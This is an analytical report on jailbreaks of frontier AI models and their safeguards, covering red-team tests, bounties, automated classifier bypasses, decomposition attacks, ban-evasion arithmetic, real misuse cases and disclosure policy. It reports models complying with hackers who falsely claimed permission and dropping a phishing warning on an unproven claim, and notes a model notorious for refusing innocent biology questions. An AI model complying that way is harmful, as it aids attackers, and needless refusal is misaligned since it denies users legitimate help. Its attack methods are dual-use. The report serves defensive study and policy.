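FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. It requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with CBRNE weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard. FAR.AI suggests governments could require it when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

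Timm and colleagues chose a standard that companies can meet with defences already used elsewhere in the industry. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, and filtering requests and answers separately. They also recommend training models not to let users override standing instructions, and testing combinations of jailbreaks instead of single prompts. The strongest safeguards in the test appeared to have taken more than a year to develop, but a company starting now can copy much of that work.

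The standard is deliberately low, so passing it does not show that a model is secure. Developers could train their models to resist the listed techniques without making them much safer against others. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and plans to update the list, which should limit this problem.

A more basic gap is that the standard ignores harmless requests. A model that refused everything would pass. Fable 5 blocked every unmodified harmful request, but it was also notorious for blocking innocent biology questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same kind. The index also includes a test of whether the model still refuses when common adversarial techniques are used.

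### Newer models

All four companies have released newer models since FAR.AI's July test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses attacks from public red-teaming competitions, estimates the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

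Jailbreaks again succeeded more often against Google's model than OpenAI's, but they sometimes worked on both. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9% chance of success per attempt would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. At 6.2%, the attacker would need 11 attempts for the same odds.

In Gray Swan's November competition, where participants could adapt their attacks, the chance that an attempt would break a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for the weakest of 24 models. These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because a break in one attempt does not show that the same jailbreak would work on most other requests. A low average could come from a few attacks that nearly always succeed or from many that occasionally do, and the first case would be much more worrying.

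SpaceXAI may have improved its safeguards considerably. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which the company updates as new models appear, ranks Grok 4.7 High third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh. The two companies' models were in the opposite order in F5's August ranking. One vendor's ranking is not enough to show that Grok now resists the combinations that unlocked Grok 4.5, but it suggests that a developer can strengthen weak safeguards quickly.

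Safeguards can also get worse between releases. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether the model would help people evade biological screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version rarely refused when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. Every version with the full set of safeguards refused. The test measured refusals rather than jailbreaks, but it shows how one safeguard can make up for a weakness in another. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

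## Whether determined attackers can break the best-defended models

FAR.AI's July test did not include attackers who keep adapting their approach to a model's responses. Specialists who do this get much further. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, though finding one in the best-defended systems took hours instead of minutes. In June 2026, its staff got forbidden answers about hacking from Claude Fable 5 within a few hours. After about two more days, they still could not reliably get the model to carry out a complete attack.

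### The public challenge of early 2025

In early 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the classifiers that guard its models. Participants had seven days to get harmful answers to eight questions, and a universal jailbreak could earn up to $15,000. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) puts the total effort at about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, but only one fully universal jailbreak emerged.

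The 3,700 hours are the combined time of all participants, including those who failed, so a single attacker might need fewer. Whoever found the universal jailbreak did so within a week. Success was still rare, with about 75,000 chats for each participant who got answers to all the questions.

A $15,000 prize also motivates only limited effort. A government or well-funded group could keep attacking for months, and a week-long challenge cannot show how long the defence would hold against them.

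### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of tests, often run with the models' developers, in which institute staff posed as attackers. The universal jailbreaks they found got answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The Institute measures a safeguard's strength by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It does not name the models. The report and Davies give these times:

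| Comparison | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two leading systems released six months apart (biology) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biology | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the experts broke the older system with a weakness that was already public, but they had to invent a universal jailbreak for the newer one, released half a year later. Published jailbreaks therefore gave attackers nearly everything they needed against one leading system and much less against the other.

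Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking, what tools they already have and how lucky they are. The team also gains experience with each test, so the increase from ten minutes to seven hours may understate how much the safeguards improved.

The improvement came mainly from developers' spending on safeguards, not from models becoming more intelligent. The Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks from a competition it ran with Gray Swan. The scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitor cannot read. Developers therefore cannot count on the next model being harder to jailbreak unless they improve its safeguards.

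Davies also warned that attackers had developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. He thought developers were "a long way from cracking it" when defending against dedicated attackers.

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues reported that an automated search got past the biology classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The search took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210 for GPT-5. It used accounts that were exempt from bans.

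### The attacks on Fable 5 before its launch

Before releasing Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff attack the safeguards. They spent thousands of hours in total, and Anthropic reported on 12 June that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Most of the detailed results concern hacking. Anthropic gave testers realistic tasks, such as creating ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models could usually complete, so that a failure would probably reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Many testers attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5 itself. Anthropic reports these results:

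| Testers | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
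| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two methods | A narrow jailbreak that exploited a flaw in Firefox, and others on simpler tasks |

Two other firms, 10a Labs and ALICE, could not get the model to complete any of the tasks they tried. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get it to create ransomware.

The Institute's result is the most worrying, because its staff are experienced, could choose their own methods and attacked the final version of the safeguards. When Fable 5 came out, they were still working on their attack and thought changes to it might make longer attacks succeed. The Institute cautioned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the test was short and its staff had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

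Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. The attacker could send up to 400 messages and go back to an earlier point in the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% against the ordinary Opus 4.8, and 5% against Fable 5. Because the same attacker was used against all three, this is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger than those of earlier Claude models, though a human expert might still succeed where the attacker failed.

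Another outside partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on Fable 5 with no more success. The model complied with none of the partner's harmful requests about hacking. Timm and colleagues later found that recombined public methods also failed, which makes this result more convincing.

### What the testers could not do

Participants in the bounties faced obstacles that a real attacker could avoid. They had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks like the one in February. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

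Being able to go back and retry a blocked step matters a great deal for long tasks. Suppose a jailbreak gets each step past the safeguards 90% of the time. If the first block ends the attempt, a 30-step attack succeeds only about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30). If the attacker can retry each blocked step with the same chance of success, getting through all 30 steps takes about 33 step attempts on average. A bounty that makes people start over after a block can therefore make a safeguard look much stronger than it would be against someone with full access.

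Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back and still mostly failed, which partly answers this objection. Trajectory Labs also spent about five days applying the February technique to safeguards like Fable 5's and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks. The technique had taken its inventors months to develop, so five days was too short to rule out that it could work against these safeguards.

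The public bounty drew far more attempts than the private one, but it tested Opus 4.8, whose internal probe Anthropic had trained separately. The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself, but its short duration and the checks on participants kept the number of attempts low.

None of these tests shows how long an expert would need to get past Fable 5's biology safeguards. The Institute's seven-hour search and the February attack targeted biology, but on older systems.

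### A higher bar for "universal"

The standard for a universal jailbreak also rose between the 2025 challenge and the Fable 5 tests. Participants in the challenge had to get the model to answer eight questions. For Fable 5's hacking safeguards, Anthropic counts a jailbreak as universal if it unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously", and many of those tasks require the model to take a long series of actions.

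By the standard of the 2025 challenge, the Institute's jailbreak for single questions might have counted as universal or come close.

The higher bar makes sense for hacking, where much of the danger comes from a model doing the work itself, but it makes less sense for biology. Someone trying to grow a pathogen has to do the laboratory work anyway, and a series of accurate answers could be what they lack.

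### Results since the launch

As of 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It said that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the original and updated safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

0DIN, an outside bug bounty programme for generative AI, was less impressed. When one Fable 5 jailbreak drew publicity in June, 0DIN announced that it already had 11 and wrote, "The door keeps closing. It just never latches." But 0DIN earns money from jailbreaks, and a count of them does not show how much each one unlocks. Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor.

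*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports a much larger automated test. Researchers used four kinds of attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Five other AI models checked every apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed. Most attacks failed, but some succeeded. Because the requests covered many kinds of harm, a successful attack did not necessarily get past the special safeguards for hacking or biology.

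Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking it and sent more than 6,500 requests, according to Anthropic. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and could not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

The firm reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was work its rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that looked defensive or educational, a form of the decomposition attack that critics of safeguards describe. Four of these ten produced a working attack, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. Running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would show whether this is true.

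10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 questions, both on subjects with legitimate uses, and produced no working attacks in 24 tests on vulnerable code.

Anthropic's summary of these results is weaker than its June statement. In September, it wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Anthropic describes such a jailbreak as universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model, so a universal jailbreak that took specialists months and stayed secret might not qualify. The change in wording does not mean that somebody had found a universal jailbreak, since Anthropic had introduced its severity scale only that summer.

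More people can now look for weaknesses in the safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5, a general-purpose model, the same hacking safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 was allowed to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the newest Fable model, which also has hacking and biology safeguards, on 9 November. By early December, the public had been able to attack it for less than a month.

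### The attackers whom cost deters

A longer search stops people who would give up before finishing it. Suppose that every hour of searching has the same chance of success, and that a given person needs T hours on average. If that person gives up after h hours, the chance of success is

1 − e^(−h/T)

An expert who needs seven hours on average will succeed within 40 hours 99.7% of the time. The Institute expects a novice to need "far longer" than its experts did. If a novice needed 100 times as long (a made-up figure), they would succeed within 40 hours only about 5.6% of the time.

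Strong safeguards therefore mainly stop people who lack skill or patience, such as an angry individual or a small group with no technical members. Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist lower-skilled attackers. Such people might have less time and money and would struggle to reproduce the February attack. Its queries cost a few hundred dollars, but the months of work by specialists were a much larger expense.

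States can afford that expense. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, all 3,700 hours of the 2025 challenge would cost $555,000, a small sum for an intelligence agency. An agency can also hire professional jailbreakers and give them as long as they need. High costs may slow an agency down but are unlikely to stop it.

Criminal groups are harder to predict. Some have money and skilled hackers, so whether they try to break a model depends on what it would add to their existing tools. The cost of finding a jailbreak would deter them if it exceeded the value of the model's help, but a model that finds serious flaws in widely used software could be worth a great deal to them.

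Skill at jailbreaking is also different from knowledge of weapons. Anthropic's severity scale has one score for how far a jailbreak advances people who know hacking and another for how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A trained biologist who wants to cause harm may be no better than a novice at getting past a classifier, and someone who breaks models for fun may know no biology. When safeguards are strong, an attacker needs both skills or has to recruit someone else, who might refuse or go to the police.

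The UK AI Security Institute considers delay valuable even though safeguards will not prevent all misuse. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, so dangerous abilities will eventually reach developers who do not protect them well. Strong safeguards on the best and most widely used models can postpone when those abilities become cheap and easy to get. The Institute calls the time before that happens an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the same abilities, governments can prepare and society can become more resilient. A patient expert still gets past the safeguards during that time, so the buffer helps most against threats that depend on many people having access.

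### When one expert does the work for everyone

The calculation for a single novice assumes that everyone works alone and keeps the result secret. If 100 novices each spend 40 hours and have a 5.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.7%, the same as for the lone expert. If that person posts the jailbreak, the other 99 no longer need to search.

Anthropic's severity scale includes a score for how discoverable a jailbreak is. The score is highest if the jailbreak is already public or so easy to find that it might as well be, and zero if it requires months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

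Many of the specialists with the best results limit what they share. The Institute reports its jailbreaks to developers and works with them on fixes. Davies and colleagues published the main idea of their February attack but withheld some details and the prompts that people had found by hand. Trajectory Labs tried the technique for five days without success, which suggests that publishing a method is much less dangerous than posting a finished prompt. But developers cannot rely on everyone who finds a jailbreak to limit what they share.

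The form of a jailbreak also affects how easily it spreads. Anyone can copy a jailbreak that is only a paragraph of text. People can share jailbreak software too, but users need the skill to run it and to repair it when the safeguards change. Trajectory Labs' narrow pre-launch jailbreak of the Fable safeguards needed custom software and repeated attempts, and the firm spent five days adapting it after Anthropic changed the safeguards.

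The most serious case would be a universal jailbreak of a Fable-class model that anyone could paste into a chat window. Anthropic said at launch that it would quickly update its defences if a public universal jailbreak appeared. The damage would depend on how many people used the jailbreak before the update and what they got from it.

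## What providers can do once a jailbreak works

After someone gets past a closed model's safeguards, the developer can still notice the misuse, ban the account and fix the weakness for every user at once. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer, so the ability to respond is the clearest safety advantage of closed access. But attackers keep whatever they obtained before the developer reacted. In several of the most serious known cases, they had already broken into governments and companies by then.

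### Searching for a jailbreak and using one

People who search for a jailbreak attract attention because most of their attempts fail, and the developer can flag the account each time a classifier blocks a prompt. Davies and colleagues were exempt from bans when their automated search sent about 660,000 queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker without that exemption would have to spread the queries over many accounts.

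How many depends on the developer's rule for bans:

accounts needed = queries × share flagged / flags that trigger a ban

Suppose the developer bans an account at its tenth flag in a month, and the classifiers flag half of the search's queries. Both figures are invented, since developers have good reason to keep their real rules secret. The search's 660,000 queries would produce 330,000 flags, so the attacker would need 33,000 accounts, each lasting about 20 queries. If a phone number and a means of payment cost $5 per account, the accounts would cost $165,000, compared with about $330 for the queries. An attacker who kept the flagged share down to 5% would still need 3,300 accounts.

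A stricter rule would make the search harder but would also ban some honest users. Cunningham and colleagues measured a false-flag rate of 0.05% for their final design. At that rate, someone who sends 2,000 harmless requests a month would get one false flag a month on average. If false flags are independent, a ban at the first flag would remove 63% of such users every month. A ban at the third would remove 8%, and a ban at the tenth about one in nine million. A security professional who sends as many requests but sets off the classifiers 5% of the time would get about 100 flags a month and lose the account under any of these rules, unless the developer had vetted that person separately.

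A finished jailbreak is much harder to notice because it works by not setting off the classifiers. If an attacker uses one to ask 20 questions, and each has a 2% chance of being flagged, there is a 67% chance that none are flagged and almost no chance that ten are. The developer may still find the account later by learning what the jailbreak looks like and searching stored conversations for it. But Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for only 30 days, so if it first heard of a jailbreak in mid-July, its search would miss any use in early June.

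Sharing a jailbreak makes it easier to detect. If 1,000 people paste the same text, the developer receives 1,000 nearly identical requests, and its staff can read the forum where the text was posted. Someone who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly leaves far less evidence. Monitoring therefore works best against people who copy public jailbreaks and worst against skilled, patient attackers, who are also the most likely to get past the safeguards in the first place.

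Developers can also look at what an account is trying to achieve instead of counting its flags. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's activity using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). One group of suspected state-backed spies received the maximum score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

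The spies stood out because the software they built let Claude carry out most stages of an attack with little human help. Anthropic assigned the scores itself, partly by using Claude, but the example is still a good reason not to rely on the volume of suspicious requests. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes, and is developing ways to detect attacks that a model runs by itself over many steps.

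### Attackers who only claimed permission

Some of the best evidence about real attackers comes from outside the AI companies. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, draws on prompt logs that hackers accidentally exposed online from their own machines. The hackers used tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the models were closed, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

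Cisco Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most of the time, the hackers claimed to have permission. They told the model that they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, and the model often complied without asking for proof. This happened "across the board", on multiple models and platforms. These attackers did not need a published universal jailbreak, because lying about having permission was usually enough.

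Some models objected too late or dropped their objections. One person claimed to be testing the protection on a home network and asked for a tool that floods a target with traffic. The model had already built a basic working version when the conversation suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. It then began to object and kept objecting, but the user already had the tool. In another case, a model warned that a bulk email campaign was close to phishing, but withdrew the warning when the operator claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former customers.

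Other attackers have used decomposition in real attacks, dividing their work so that no single request revealed its purpose. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus spread each attack over more than a dozen AI agents, giving none of them the whole objective. Cisco Talos concluded that the operators had broken into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and found little or no sign that the models resisted. A developer might have recognised the attacks by linking the agents' sessions, but had little chance of recognising them from individual requests.

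The safeguards did sometimes work. Models asked some would-be testers for proof of authorisation, and one refused to change a company's live systems despite the user's claims about a bug bounty. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios he had hoped for more protection, but said the models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who do this work for a living.

These logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, so they may not represent attackers in general. They also concern hacking, where a false claim of permission is more believable than it would be for a biological weapon. A log on the attacker's computer contains the model's replies but usually not what the developer did afterwards, so the logs are weak evidence about how many of these hackers the developers later caught. They are still strong evidence that ordinary models too readily complied with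 hackers who falsely claimed permission.

### Misuse that developers caught

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on misuse they have found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, about two a month. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes spying, fraud, surveillance, propaganda, and attempts to misuse Claude for biology and conventional weapons. Anthropic says it stopped the activity in each case and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

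In the most serious hacking cases, the attackers had already done a lot of harm. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI at every stage, including to automatically rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The spies that Guru and colleagues gave the maximum score had also broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries before Anthropic reported on them in November 2025.

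Anthropic also found several criminal groups it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. The groups stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. They also stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Three weeks is a long time for these attackers, who in another case went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

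Developers sometimes catch people at an earlier stage. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Anthropic may have stopped many of the users while they were still preparing, or they may have carried out the later stages without Claude.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that were trying to develop malware, including a program for controlling other people's computers remotely. OpenAI connected the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because their users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. The connection would have been harder to make from the chats or the channel alone.

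People also tell chatbots things that they would hide from an investigator. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), members of a covert influence operation asked ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. In February, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that investigators had found online activity matching tactics a user had described to ChatGPT. The targets included critics of China around the world. OpenAI learned about whole operations from these conversations, which it would not have seen if the same people had run an open-weight model themselves. But some of the operations were already under way when OpenAI found them.

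Only one of Anthropic's cases from this period involved a Fable or Mythos model, and in that case somebody tried to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This fits the company's claim that its strongest safeguards work, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the nine months. Many attackers may also have had no reason to try to get past its filters, because ordinary Claude models were already doing what they asked. Anyone who broke Fable 5 unnoticed would not appear in the report.

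The same problem affects every figure in these reports, because developers can count only the misuse they find. A company that reports banning 1,000 malicious accounts has missed about 111 if it catches 90% of such accounts, and 9,000 if it catches 10%. A rise in bans can likewise mean more misuse or better detection. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher grew from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that improved detection may explain part of the increase.

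Even among the cases the companies caught, the published ones are not a random sample. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones for its September report, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that investigations can begin with leads from outside partners and public sources as well as from the company's own tools.

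Leaked logs could provide a better estimate. If researchers gave a developer the account details from logs like those Cisco Talos found, the developer could check how many of the accounts it had already banned, and when. The result would still depend on which attackers leave logs behind, but the sample would not be limited to accounts the developer's own system had detected.

### Bans and stolen accounts

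A ban cuts off an attacker until they get another account. If the developer takes an average of D days to ban each account, and the attacker takes R days to replace it, the share of time during which the attacker has access is

D / (D + R)

An attacker who is banned after three weeks and needs one day to get a replacement account has access 95% of the time. If the developer bans each account within an hour, this falls to 4%. Faster detection and harder sign-up both help, but making sign-up slightly harder does little if the developer takes weeks to detect the attacker.

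Stolen accounts weaken bans further. Axios reports that some of the hackers in the Cisco Talos logs appeared to be using compromised company accounts and access keys. These accounts have a real customer's name, payment record and history, so identity checks at sign-up don't help. Much of their traffic may also be legitimate, which makes the attacker's requests harder to spot. Blocking a stolen key also interrupts the victim's business, so the developer needs to be fairly sure before it acts.

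Banned users also come back or go elsewhere. In October 2025, OpenAI described an influence operation, probably from Russia, that had returned after an earlier disruption. It was using ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI was increasingly finding groups that used several AI models at once, and a ban by one company leaves their accounts with other companies open. Anthropic and OpenAI say they share what they learn with other companies where appropriate, which should make switching harder. When a model refused to help one attacker in the Cisco Talos logs find weaknesses in an app, the attacker switched to an uncensored model and later copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

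### Repairing the safeguards

Once a developer has confirmed that a reported jailbreak works, it can retrain its classifiers on variations of the jailbreak, generated the same way Anthropic produces its original training examples. Before deploying the new version, the developer needs to check that it still blocks old jailbreaks and doesn't make the model too much worse for honest users.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) showed that defences can learn from a single example of each kind of jailbreak. The researchers automatically generated similar jailbreaks from each example for several defences to learn from. The best method, which retrained a classifier that screened prompts, cut the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by more than 15. If a jailbreak had worked 60% of the time, reductions of that size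 would leave it working 0.25% of the time, or 4% if altered. The tests used known research attacks on 2024 models, so they do not show how a retrained classifier would fare against an expert who kept adapting.

Companies rarely publish how long they take to fix a jailbreak. The clearest recent example is Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon reported in June 2026. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the US government's order of 12 June. Training it may have taken only a small part of that time, since the company was also reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government.

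Anthropic has since promised to respond faster in an emergency. It says it will begin deploying temporary measures immediately if it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It also announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. As of early December, no public emergency had tested these promises.

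A fast repair matters most when a jailbreak is spreading. Suppose ten people use a new jailbreak on the day it appears, and the number of users doubles every two days. If the developer repairs the weakness after four days, 40 people are using the jailbreak, compared with 5,120 if the repair takes 18 days. Real jailbreaks won't spread this regularly, but the delay before anyone reports one matters as much as the delay between the report and the repair. The Reddit jailbreak that Fire and colleagues tested had been public for more than seven months, far longer than a company needs to retrain a classifier.

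Some repairs are also easy to get around. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny the Liberator said that, to his knowledge, none of his jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. When people told him a prompt had stopped working, he said, a few retries or small changes of wording were enough to make it work again. He was talking about models such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and he is not a neutral judge, but Shen and colleagues found much the same with jailbreaks from 2023.

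Later results suggest that developers have improved. The bug bounty programme 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. 0DIN considers 11 a minimum because it had only three days to test Fable 5 before Anthropic suspended access. Opus 4.8 came out only shortly before Fable 5, yet 0DIN counted far more jailbreaks on it, which suggests that much of the improvement came from stronger safeguards on Fable 5 rather than quick repairs to Opus 4.8.

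A developer may also be unable to repair a weakness quickly. Under its draft severity scale, Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's rating if the technique exploits a fundamental ability of the model that would take a long time to patch. When a quick repair isn't possible, the developer can block a whole subject, send the affected requests to a weaker model or withdraw the model. These measures work within hours, but they also take the model's help away from legitimate users.

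### Publishing a jailbreak or reporting it privately

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell. A public demonstration puts more pressure on the developer than an email does, because customers and regulators can see it. That is a serious argument for publishing when companies ignore or dismiss private reports, as some did with those from Fire and colleagues and from FAR.AI.

Research also depends on published methods. Timm and colleagues could compare four companies' models because they had many public techniques to build on. If developers share nothing, each has to discover the same attacks separately. Publication also warns companies that the finder did not think to contact, and a method that works on one company's model may also work on another's.

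Security researchers made similar arguments about ordinary software long before chatbots existed. Anthropic cites their view that responsible public disclosure does more good than harm, because a report is worth more to the people who repair a flaw than to those who want to exploit it. "Responsible" usually means that the finder tells the company first and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing.

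This custom does not fit jailbreaks perfectly. When a researcher publishes a flaw in ordinary software, the people who run it can install an update or switch off the affected feature. Users of a closed model can't repair its safeguards, so they gain less from learning the exact prompt, while anyone who wants to misuse it can paste it in at once. A software patch also usually removes the flaw, but a retrained classifier may only make a jailbreak less likely to work. If the method works on other models too, the finder has to give several companies time to respond, and some may not intend to.

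Private reporting therefore has the stronger case when a jailbreak unlocks the most dangerous subjects and the developer is willing to fix it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the result and the general weakness while withholding the working prompt. Davies and colleagues did roughly this with their February attack, and FAR.AI held back some of the attacks in its July test. Outsiders then learn which companies have a problem, but they have to trust the researchers on details they cannot reproduce.

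For open-weight models, reporting a jailbreak privately can help the developer improve the next version, but it can't protect the copies already in use. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it announced a $500,000 challenge to find new risks in them. Pliny announced a jailbreak of the models publicly instead of submitting it privately, as Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reported.

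### Bounties and Pliny's withheld jailbreak

Companies offer bug bounties to make private reporting worth the finder's time. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, and in July 2026 Anthropic opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for jailbreaks of Fable 5's hacking safeguards. Bounties attract people the company would never have hired, and the company learns about weaknesses early. They work less well for finders who want public credit, or who think companies should not be able to buy their silence.

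Paying a bounty also doesn't guarantee that the finder has behaved well. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had broken into and tried to extort. He also appeared to search other people's bounty reports for information about his targets. Those bounties were for ordinary software flaws, but someone could sell a jailbreak to a developer and keep using it until the developer fixed the flaw.

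AI may also slow the programmes down. Cisco Talos repeatedly saw unskilled people use models to find flaws, write up the results and submit them, hoping to be paid. It expects many of these reports to have little value and their senders to be unable to answer questions about them. If the same happens to jailbreak programmes, staff will have to sort through more weak reports before they reach those describing dangerous jailbreaks.

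In July 2026, Pliny, who usually posts the jailbreaks he finds, announced that he had a universal one and would not release it. No developer or independent tester is known to have confirmed it. His record makes the claim plausible, but a month earlier he and Anthropic had disagreed about whether his reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was a real one. They might disagree about this one too, since people define "universal" differently.

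If the jailbreak works, withholding it prevents thousands of people from copying it. But that doesn't help developers fix their models unless Pliny has also shown it to them, and someone else could find the same method and be less careful with it. An outside body could check whether the jailbreak works without publishing the prompt. The UK AI Security Institute already tests jailbreaks and reports them to developers in confidence, so it could try Pliny's on a fixed set of requests and publish only how often it worked and on which models.

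## How much a jailbroken model helps an attacker

A successful jailbreak may still yield wrong answers, or correct ones that the attacker could have found with a search engine. In 2025, researchers found that many jailbreaks made models much less accurate, but in a 2026 study the strongest model tested lost little accuracy. Trials with volunteers suggest that models help novices a great deal with biology problems on a screen and much less with laboratory work. AI agents can now complete hacking tasks that most volunteers could not, even with a chatbot's help.

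### The jailbreak tax

Many jailbreaks give the model extra work, such as decoding a disguised question or playing a role, which can distract it from the question and make its answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this loss of quality. The loss is hard to measure on harmful requests because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and outside researchers rarely have an unguarded version of the same model for comparison.

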